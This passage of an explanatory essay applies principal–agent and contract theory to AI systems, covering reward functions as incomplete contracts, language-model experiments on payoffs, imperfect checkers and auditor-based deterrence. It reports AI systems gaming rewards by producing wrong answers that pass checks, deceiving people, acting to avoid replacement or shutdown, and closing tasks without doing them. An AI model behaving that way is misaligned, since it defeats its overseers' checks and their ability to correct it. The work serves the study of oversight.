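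The algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best behaviour under fixed contracts and improving the contracts while holding that behaviour fixed. The solution settles at the last step of the job first and then at the earlier steps, so a job with *T* steps needs at most *T* + 1 rounds.

For larger problems, the principal and the agent both learn by estimating the long-run value of each action in each state. The principal uses her estimates to choose an action for the agent, and linear programming finds the cheapest payments that make him prefer it. A payment that is slightly too low may lead him to choose a different action, so Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding small extra payments, which they call nudging. In randomly generated games where each action had two possible outcomes, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum even without nudging. However, the principal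 picked the best action to recommend in only about 90 per cent of states.

Ivanov and colleagues also tried the method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the players earn the most in total if each leaves the other's coins alone. Players who learn independently usually fail to cooperate. On a 7 × 7 grid, the trained principal got the players to earn as much in total as fully cooperative players, by paying them just over 30 per cent of that total. The researchers then trained new players from scratch under these contracts. The new players followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states and earned nearly the same total. When the researchers instead paid out the same budget as a constant share of the total reward, the players earned much less.

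In this experiment, the principal had two advantages that the hospital lacks. She could see both players' moves, so there was no hidden action. During training she also had access to the players' own value estimates, which a software vendor is unlikely to share with a customer.

### An agent with a wrong model of the world

The agent may also have learned the wrong probabilities. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the true probabilities and an agent who doesn't. The contract has to make the intended action best according to the agent's beliefs, but the principal's expected payment depends on the true probabilities. She therefore saves money by tying payments to results the agent thinks are more likely than they are.

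Suppose careful work earns the classifier a top test score 10 per cent of the time and careless work 5 per cent, but the vendor believes careful work earns one 30 per cent of the time. Careful work costs him 2. If the hospital pays 8 for a top score and nothing otherwise, he thinks careful work raises his average pay by 0.25 × 8 = 2, which just covers the cost. He expects average pay of 2.4 but gets 0.8, so he loses an average of 1.2 per job. The hospital's average payment of 0.8 is a quarter of the 3.2 it paid in the first section, where the vendor knew the odds and the bonus was 4.

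Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small random problems. With a mistaken agent, the principal promised more and paid less than with an agent who shared her model, and she ended up better off.

The principal has to discover a mistake in the agent's beliefs before she can exploit it. She can learn his beliefs only from his choices, because the outcomes of the work follow the true probabilities whatever he believes. In the simulations, she started with about 300 candidate models of his beliefs and updated their probabilities after each of 200 episodes. She identified his model reliably when each episode had three steps, but not always when it had only one. Small errors about his beliefs could still leave her much worse off.

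These simulations come with no proof that the method works in general, and the principal in them sees every action. The agent also never revises his model, however far his pay falls short of what he expects, so the results apply less to an agent who keeps learning.

### When the principal has to learn the contract

A principal who deals with many agents can also learn by trial. As Dütting and colleagues' results for repeated purchases showed, this can take a very long time if the contract may set a different payment for each outcome. Her regret is again her total shortfall from the best fixed contract. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, show that learning is much faster when the agent can only work or shirk, and they survey earlier results under other assumptions. The table leaves out logarithmic factors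 and, except in the second row, factors that don't depend on the number of rounds *T*:

| What the principal can assume | Guaranteed limit on regret |
|---|---|
| *m* possible outcomes and nothing else | *T*^(1−1/(2*m*+1)) |
| *n* possible actions, with *n* small | *m*ⁿ*T*^(4/5) |
| More effort makes good results likelier, with diminishing returns | *T*^(20/21) |
| Agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort, and no narrow range of costs is too common | *T*^(3/4) |
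| Two actions, and agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort | *T*^(2/3) |
| The same, and the cost never changes | *T*^(1/2) |

In the earlier example with 1,000 rounds and tests on 10 records, the limit, ignoring constant factors, is about 740 in the first row, 100 in the fifth and 32 in the last. Poiani and colleagues prove that their two results can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

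Their example, like that of Saig and colleagues, is a vendor who trains a classifier. The principal knows how likely each score is after careful and after careless work, but not what careful work costs this vendor. As before, the vendor works carefully if the gap in expected pay between careful and careless work covers his extra cost. For each gap, the principal can calculate the cheapest contract that creates it, so she only has to learn which gap to offer, however many scores are possible.

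A slightly larger gap can require a much higher payment, so trying evenly spaced gaps may miss the best contract by a wide margin. Poiani and colleagues therefore space them unevenly. If the vendor's cost never changes, the principal can find that cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the first section's example, careful work succeeded 80 per cent of the time and careless work 30 per cent. If the hospital offers a bonus of 4 and about eight in ten classifiers succeed, careful work must cost the vendor at most 2. If only three in ten succeed, it must cost more. Once the range is narrow, the hospital offers slightly more than its estimate requires and stops experimenting.

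This search assumes the vendor thinks only about the current purchase. A vendor who expects to deal with the hospital again could work carelessly at first to make his costs seem high, as a far-sighted agent in repeated delegation may hide a good option.

### Language models that respond to the stated payoff

All this theory assumes the agent wants to be paid. Experiments with language models usually state the payoffs in the prompt and record what the model chooses. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models and 4 leading proprietary ones in a game about costly warnings.

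Each of two agents must choose one option from a list. It can see what each option is worth, but not which one is unsafe. Only the other agent can find that out, by incurring a query cost *k* and giving up a small task worth 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. The query is a hidden effort that mainly helps the agent being warned.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a fixed script. A query then always led to team success, which was worth 1 in total, and not querying always led to failure. The model being tested received a share *α* of that success, so a query paid off for it only if

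*α* ≥ 0.35 + *k*.

With a query cost of 0.10, the share has to be at least 45 per cent. At 30 per cent, the model gains 0.30 from querying but gives up 0.45, even though the team gains 1.

Each model made 3,015 decisions at nine different query costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to querying close to the predicted share. On average, the share at which they queried half of the time was 1.3, 3.0 and 2.4 percentage points from the prediction. The table shows how often they queried near the boundary:

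| Model | Query loses 0.05 | Query breaks even | Query gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

At the break-even point, Opus did what the principal would prefer, as contract theory conventionally assumes agents will. Nemotron almost never did, so a principal who wanted it to query would have had to pay slightly more than the calculated minimum.

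### Trained dispositions that override the payoff

In the same experiment, Anthropic's Fable 5 queried nearly every time, including in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where querying made it worse off. Raising its share of the team's success from low to high changed its query rate by less than 5 percentage points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also queried more than half the time at every share and cost, though a higher share raised its rate by 23 points.

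These models understood the payoffs. When asked which choice had the higher payoff, Fable, Muse, Opus and Sol always answered correctly. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

Even Opus did not always maximise its payoff. It queried in 46.3 per cent of all decisions where querying lowered its payoff, but in only 14.8 per cent of those where the loss was 0.05, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. A principal who tested it only near the boundary, where the loss is small, would have been misled about how it responds to low pay.

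*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), an early study of this problem, treated the conflict between a model's trained objectives and its user's wishes as a principal–agent problem. In one of its experiments, which Phelps describes in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, a shopping assistant has to help a customer choose a film, and the customer wants to watch Nazi propaganda. Phelps presents this as a case of alignment training overriding the user's request. The agent's behaviour reflects the company that trained it as well as the customer.

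A model's disposition can help or hurt the principal. She saves money if the model issues warnings without being paid, but if it refuses a task she wants done, a higher bonus may not change that.

### Models that keep the small reward

When Malenfant had copies of the same model play both roles, some models avoided querying. With a query cost of 0.10, each agent gets 0.55 if both query and choose correctly, but only 0.35 if both do just their own small tasks. Yet Google's small Gemma 4B queried 2.3 per cent of the time and completed its own task 67.4 per cent of the time. Its teams never succeeded, while teams that chose at random succeeded about 12 per cent of the time.

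This could be a sensible response to a partner expected to shirk, even though it looks like shirking itself. If only one agent queries, the team still fails, and that agent has given up 0.35 and paid 0.10 for nothing. The contract therefore has two stable outcomes: both agents query, or neither does. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the better one every time, and Opus did so 78 per cent of the time.

Some failures have nothing to do with incentives. Only 7.4 per cent of Mistral NeMo 12B's answers followed the required format, so its lack of success is weak evidence about whether it would cooperate. Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8 per cent of the time but successfully passed on what it learned only 9.2 per cent of the time, so a higher payment for querying would not have helped much.

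Fable 5 behaved quite differently here than with the scripted partner. It queried in only 26.7 per cent of cases, and its teams never succeeded. When Malenfant raised the query cost from 0 to 0.40, the model's query rate fell from 55.6 per cent to zero. A query guaranteed success with the scripted partner, which may explain part of the difference. The same model can therefore appear selfless in one version of a task and appear to shirk in another, so a test for shirking should resemble the work the principal wants done.

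### How far a described payoff can stand for a real one

In Malenfant's payoff tests, the models read about points but received nothing they could use later. A model that maximises its points may simply be following an instruction to do so. The tests are still useful to a principal who will give the deployed agent the same kind of objective, but they don't show that the agent would work less if she stopped paying. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, but stresses that we can't be sure what such agents are optimising.

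Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that a promise in a prompt is not a contract. An agent that maximises its payoff will act the same way under two descriptions if both leave it with the same possible actions and payoffs. A sentence such as "your bonus depends on quality" can change what a model believes, but no bonus exists unless the system provides one. Su therefore counts something as a real incentive only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it affects what the agent can do or get.

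To measure the response, Su defines the elasticity of an incentive as

(percentage change in return) ÷ (percentage change in the incentive),

where the return is the value of the successful tasks divided by the resources used, and everything else stays fixed. An elasticity of zero means that the change made no difference to the return.

In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks with checkable answers, motivating language in the prompts had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). When the system allocated more computing resources, the success rate on the hardest group of tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that such an allocation raises the return only if fewer than about 21 per cent of tasks would have succeeded without it, since 1/4.8 is about 0.21.

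But the second result doesn't show that the prospect of more resources changed the models' behaviour. A model with a larger computing budget may solve more problems even if it isn't told why it received the budget. Suppose doubling the budget doubles the cost and raises the success rate from 60 to 90 per cent. The return then falls by 25 per cent and the elasticity is −0.25, but nobody has tested whether the model would work differently to obtain the budget. A better test would be to offer a model the resources only if its initial work passes inspection, and compare that work with the initial work of a model that gets them regardless. Su also reports large gains in a simulation of long-term work, but the simulated agents are designed to respond to incentives.

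Su's and Malenfant's findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Malenfant's models chose between two described options, and changing the numbers changed which option was better. Su measured whether models completed tasks, and motivating language may not help a model that is already doing as well as it can. A model's response to described payoffs can therefore be reasonable evidence of which option it will choose, but poor evidence that a bonus would make it work harder.

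In another of Malenfant's experiments, an automatic method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote each model's instructions and kept the versions that scored well. Muse's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The unsafe option in these games was always the one with the highest visible value, and Muse's new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best. Muse's team success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when he made the option with the lowest visible value the unsafe one.

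For Opus, GEPA produced three sets of instructions that all achieved 100 per cent team success. With one set, Opus queried every time, and with the other two it almost never did. A principal who paid for team success would have paid the same for all three, but only the instructions that made Opus query kept working when the regularity disappeared. Malenfant's own training method, CREDIT, uses sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, and it credits a query only if the query improves the result in every game in the set. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus reliably queried and passed on warnings, whichever option was unsafe.

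## Reward functions read as contracts

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function, which gives each output or action a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Like a contract, a reward function fixes in advance how each measurable result will count. The comparison fits some elements better than others:

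| In a contract | In training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Reward | The reward costs the designer nothing and can be negative |
| Measured result | Score from tests, human raters or another model | Training can use millions of scores |
| Hidden action | The computation and intermediate steps behind an output | The designer can record many steps but may not be able to interpret them |
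| Best response | The behaviour that training makes likely | Training moves towards the best response gradually and may never reach it |
| The agent's preferences | The system's tendencies | A contract takes preferences as given, while training changes them |

The designer of a reward function can subtract points for failure, and a large reward is no more expensive for her than a small one. The hospital in the first section couldn't charge the vendor for failing, so it had to leave the vendor a surplus of 1.2. The designer doesn't have this problem of motivating effort at low cost, which took up much of the earlier sections on payment. Her difficulty is finding a score that rises only when the system does what she wants.

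She also can't easily tell how a system earned its score. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons, focusing on systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others. Each model works from material that the supervisor hasn't read. Its parameters don't reveal why it acted as it did, even to someone who can inspect them. And its explanation for a decision may not match the computation that produced it. A supervisor that examined every step would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

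### Why rewards leave cases out

Economists call a contract complete if it brings about the desired behaviour in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list among the reasons drafting errors, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of thinking through and writing down every case. They see the same problems in reward functions, because designers make mistakes, some valuable things are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, for which a complete reward would need the right score for every possible output to every possible input, far too many to go through.

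Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in 2019. They mainly wanted to explain why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. They argued that law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down.

Suppose the hospital's contract doesn't specify where the vendor may keep patient records during training. If the vendor put them on a public server to save money, he could hardly defend himself by pointing out that the contract didn't forbid it, and he would know this without asking. Where the law doesn't cover something, he may still behave reasonably because he wants the next contract. Economists use the term "relational contracts" for agreements that rest on the value of a continuing relationship.

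A reward function has no such support. If it gives points for accuracy and none for privacy, nothing in the training favours privacy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on systems that, like the vendor, can interpret an incomplete instruction in light of the surrounding norms. This looks more practical now than in 2019, since language models learn a great deal about human norms from their training text. But a reward that scores only accuracy can still favour behaviour that breaks a norm the model could describe.

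### Paying for one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for one task can draw effort away from another that the contract omits. In one of their examples, schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, and teachers may then spend less time on what the tests don't capture.

Suppose the vendor divides his work between common conditions, which the hospital's test covers, and rare ones, which it doesn't. He does *a* units of work on the common conditions and *b* on the rare ones. Each unit of either kind is worth 3 to him in reputation, and the hospital also pays a bonus *s* for each unit of *a*. The work costs him

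(*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *ab*/2.

The last term is there because both kinds of work use the same staff, so more of one makes the other more costly. The vendor adds work of each kind until another unit would cost as much as it brings in:

*a* + *b*/2 = 3 + *s* and *b* + *a*/2 = 3.

Solving these two equations gives

*a* = 2 + 4*s*/3 and *b* = 2 − 2*s*/3.

The bonus therefore reduces the work on rare conditions by half as much as it increases the work on common ones. If each unit of work on common conditions is worth 1 to the hospital, the effect on the total value, before payments, depends on what a unit of work on rare conditions is worth:

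| Bonus | Common conditions | Rare conditions | Total if rare work is worth 1 | Total if rare work is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of measured work, any bonus makes the hospital worse off, even before counting what it pays. A flat fee is then better, because the vendor does some of both kinds of work for the sake of his reputation. Without that motive, he would do no work on rare conditions under any bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the job. The hospital could pay one vendor by results for the common conditions and another a flat fee for the rare ones.

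The advice to pay less for the measured task doesn't carry over directly to rewards. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, so a system that maximised its reward would behave exactly as before. The size of the vendor's bonus matters because he weighs it against his costs and his reputation, which the hospital doesn't set. Designers can add a similar counterweight by penalising a system for moving too far from how it behaved before this training, so that a smaller reward leads to a smaller change.

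### Objectives that omit something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when a system pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the objective she gives the system refers to only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. The system increases the value of this objective step by step, and she has no control over it beyond the objective she gives it.

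Their example is a program that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the program's objective. Suppose the program starts from a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being:

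| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Program's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program's own score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. A designer who evaluated the program early would conclude that the objective was working.

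Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward function has fallen to its minimum. If one of them were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the function includes.

This alone needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't: any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually pushes the total value below any given level.

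To see why the first condition matters, suppose there are only two attributes, the total value is their sum, and the sum can't exceed 10. A system that maximizes only the first attribute can raise it indefinitely at the expense of the second, and the total stays at 10. The damage in the recommendation example comes from diminishing returns, because each further unit of revenue uses up more of the shared resource than the one before.

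The theorem does not specify how soon the decline begins. It also assumes that optimisation continues to its limit, but designers who measure the right things can stop training when they see results getting worse.

One remedy is to make the system hold all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

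Another is to revise the objective as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it brings per unit of resource. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers have picked the right attributes to reward. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and there is no longer a reason to favour revenue and engagement. A designer who checks often enough can stop the program there.

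The proof that such revisions help assumes that the system never gives up more of an omitted attribute than it needs to, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the revisions. If the designer can revise the objective and hold the remaining attributes fixed, she can reach the best possible state by always rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes together.

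### Choosing among many generated answers

Acceptance rules may seem to avoid these problems, because the principal judges a finished proposal. People often have a language model generate *n* answers and keep one that passes an automatic check. This resembles delegated search, in which a threshold guarantees the principal half of the expected best value, whatever the agent prefers. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved this guarantee for a different setting, so applying it here is an inference from its assumptions.

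The assumption that the principal will keep to its acceptance rule is easier to meet when a program checks the answers. A vendor may expect the hospital to relent and accept a product below its standard, but a program will apply its threshold every time.

The checker must also read the true value *x* of each answer. A program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step comes close to this, but most checkers make mistakes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability 1/10, and a checker passes every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The table gives the chance that the user ends up with a correct answer:

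| Answers generated | Perfect checker | Imperfect checker, random choice among passing answers | Imperfect checker, system favours wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 42% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% | 24% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 69% | 1% |

More search always helps if the checker is perfect. When the checker is imperfect, more search helps only up to a point if the system has no preference among the answers that pass. If the system prefers wrong answers, more search makes the results much worse, because the system becomes almost certain to find a wrong answer that passes.

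A second checker of the same quality would raise the 1 per cent in the last row to about 80 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but it would add nothing if both made the same mistakes. Su also assumes independence in a bound on false claims of success, where the chance that a claim escapes every check is the product of the chances that it escapes each one.

The guarantee also takes the distribution of candidates as given. A system that can influence which answers it generates can produce only those that barely clear the threshold. The user still gets at least half the value of the best answer in the sample, but the sample no longer contains the answers she would have valued most. Training a system against a checker can also change the distribution, by making passing answers more common, whether right or wrong. If such training raised the share of wrong answers that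 pass from 5 to 20 per cent, and one answer in ten were still correct, only about 36 per cent of passing answers would be correct, down from 69 per cent.

This could become harder as systems improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process. But some tasks give models little opportunity to cheat. The tasks in Su's 240 runs were short and had answers that a program could check, and the rate of false claims of success was at most 1.7 per cent under any condition.

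### Deterrence by an auditor

If a quick check is unreliable, a designer can sometimes use a more demanding one and penalise whatever it catches. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in 1968. In his model, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether an answer should be examined more closely. The designer rewards both.

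The solver gains *g* from a persuasive but wrong answer, because ordinary training tends to reward answers that look right. If an audit exposes the answer, the solver's reward is lower by a penalty *P*. Giving wrong answers stops paying when

(probability of an audit) × *P* ≥ *g*.

The auditor pays *c* for each audit and earns *R* for each wrong answer it catches. Leaving aside penalties for false alarms, auditing pays when

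(share of wrong answers) × *R* ≥ *c*.

If the auditor never audited, the solver would always give wrong answers, and auditing would then be worth its cost. If the auditor always audited, the solver would stop giving wrong answers, and auditing would no longer be worth its cost. In the only equilibrium, the solver is indifferent between right and wrong answers and the auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so the auditor checks a fraction *g*/*P* of answers and a fraction *c*/*R* of answers is wrong. With *g* = 2, *P* = 10, *c* = 1 and *R* = 5, both fractions are 20 per cent.

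In this equilibrium, doubling the penalty to 20 halves the audit rate to 10 per cent but leaves the share of wrong answers at 20 per cent. To reduce that share, the designer has to make auditing more rewarding. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch to 10 halves the share of wrong answers to 10 per cent.

Two learning systems may not settle at this equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. A control program chooses among eight sets of rewards and gradually favours those that have led to good outcomes on a scale set by the designer. The scale assigns 1 to a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 to a refusal to answer and −1 to an undetected wrong answer.

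They tested the method on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. The table gives wrong programs as a share of all responses to problems held back from training:

| Training method | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
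| Both trained, simple fixed rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under the simple fixed rewards. When it attempted a problem, it was right more often than the other solvers. But it declined far more often, so it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with simple fixed rewards and scored lower on an estimate of the designer's own scale. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, and they note that programming gives unusually clean feedback because tests can run automatically. The experiment is a promising first trial of changing rewards, but it doesn't test the prediction that heavier penalties weaken auditing.

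### Whether software has anything to gain

Economists usually attribute the conflict between principal and agent to the agent's own interests, such as the vendor's wish to avoid the effort of careful work. Researchers disagree about what the equivalent is in software.

Rauba and colleagues argue that language models can have goals that conflict with their principal's, and cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted to avoid being replaced. They think economists already have the right terms for such behaviour. A model that secretly works against its user is a case of hidden action. A model that behaves well only until it has gained trust is a case of hidden information, because it conceals what kind of agent it is.

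Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that even people are not the rational maximisers of economic theory, so there is little reason to expect language models to be. They reply that the assumption may fit these models better than it fits people, since developers train them to optimise an objective. But a system trained on an objective doesn't necessarily pursue it afterwards, and some of Malenfant's models did not respond to the payoffs they were offered. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what it means for a language model to enter into a contract, and suggest treating its public release as the moment it does so. They propose research on contracts that would make agents reveal their abilities or work as intended, but they do not offer such a contract. Their paper therefore supports the vocabulary of agency theory more strongly than it supports any particular mechanism.

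Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume the opposite, that software has no interests of its own. In their view, it can still depart from the principal's wishes for three reasons. Its instructions are incomplete, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without resolving them. It may act on information the principal would have rejected, such as a misleading web page. And the principal sees the outcome but not the steps behind it.

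They conclude that incentive pay is no use here, which leaves review and limits on what the agent may do. They also give a simple model of how much to review. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent places a share *a* of its orders without review. Reviewing an order costs 1, and an unreviewed one causes average harm of *h*(1 + 1.5*a*), which grows with *a* because errors build on earlier errors. The average cost per order is

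(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + 1.5*a*).

This is lowest at *a* = (1 − *h*)/(3*h*), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With *h* = 0.3, the hospital should let 78 per cent of orders through unreviewed. With *h* = 0.8, it should let through 8 per cent, and once *h* reaches 1 it should review everything. These numbers are illustrations, and Darapaneni and colleagues point out that nobody has measured the harm or the spread of errors for a real agent.

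Their dismissal of incentives is more convincing for a finished model than for one still in training. A hospital can't make a finished model more careful by crediting its account, but a designer can make careful behaviour more common by rewarding it during training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense, so a system has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the system wants anything. Su doesn't attribute feelings or wants to agents either, but warns that incentives can create new conflicts. If an agent's rewards depend on its continued operation, a sufficiently capable agent may learn to protect itself from shutdown.

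The most important difference may be that training shapes preferences. The vendor on a free-fall contract worked less once the payments stopped, because the contract had changed his incentives but not his preferences. A trained model usually receives no reward once it is in use, but it keeps the tendencies that training gave it. The designer therefore doesn't have to keep rewarding good behaviour, but she also can't correct bad behaviour by announcing new terms. She has to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

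She can use contract theory to work out which behaviour earns the highest score, but several tendencies may earn that same score, as Malenfant found with the three sets of instructions for Opus.
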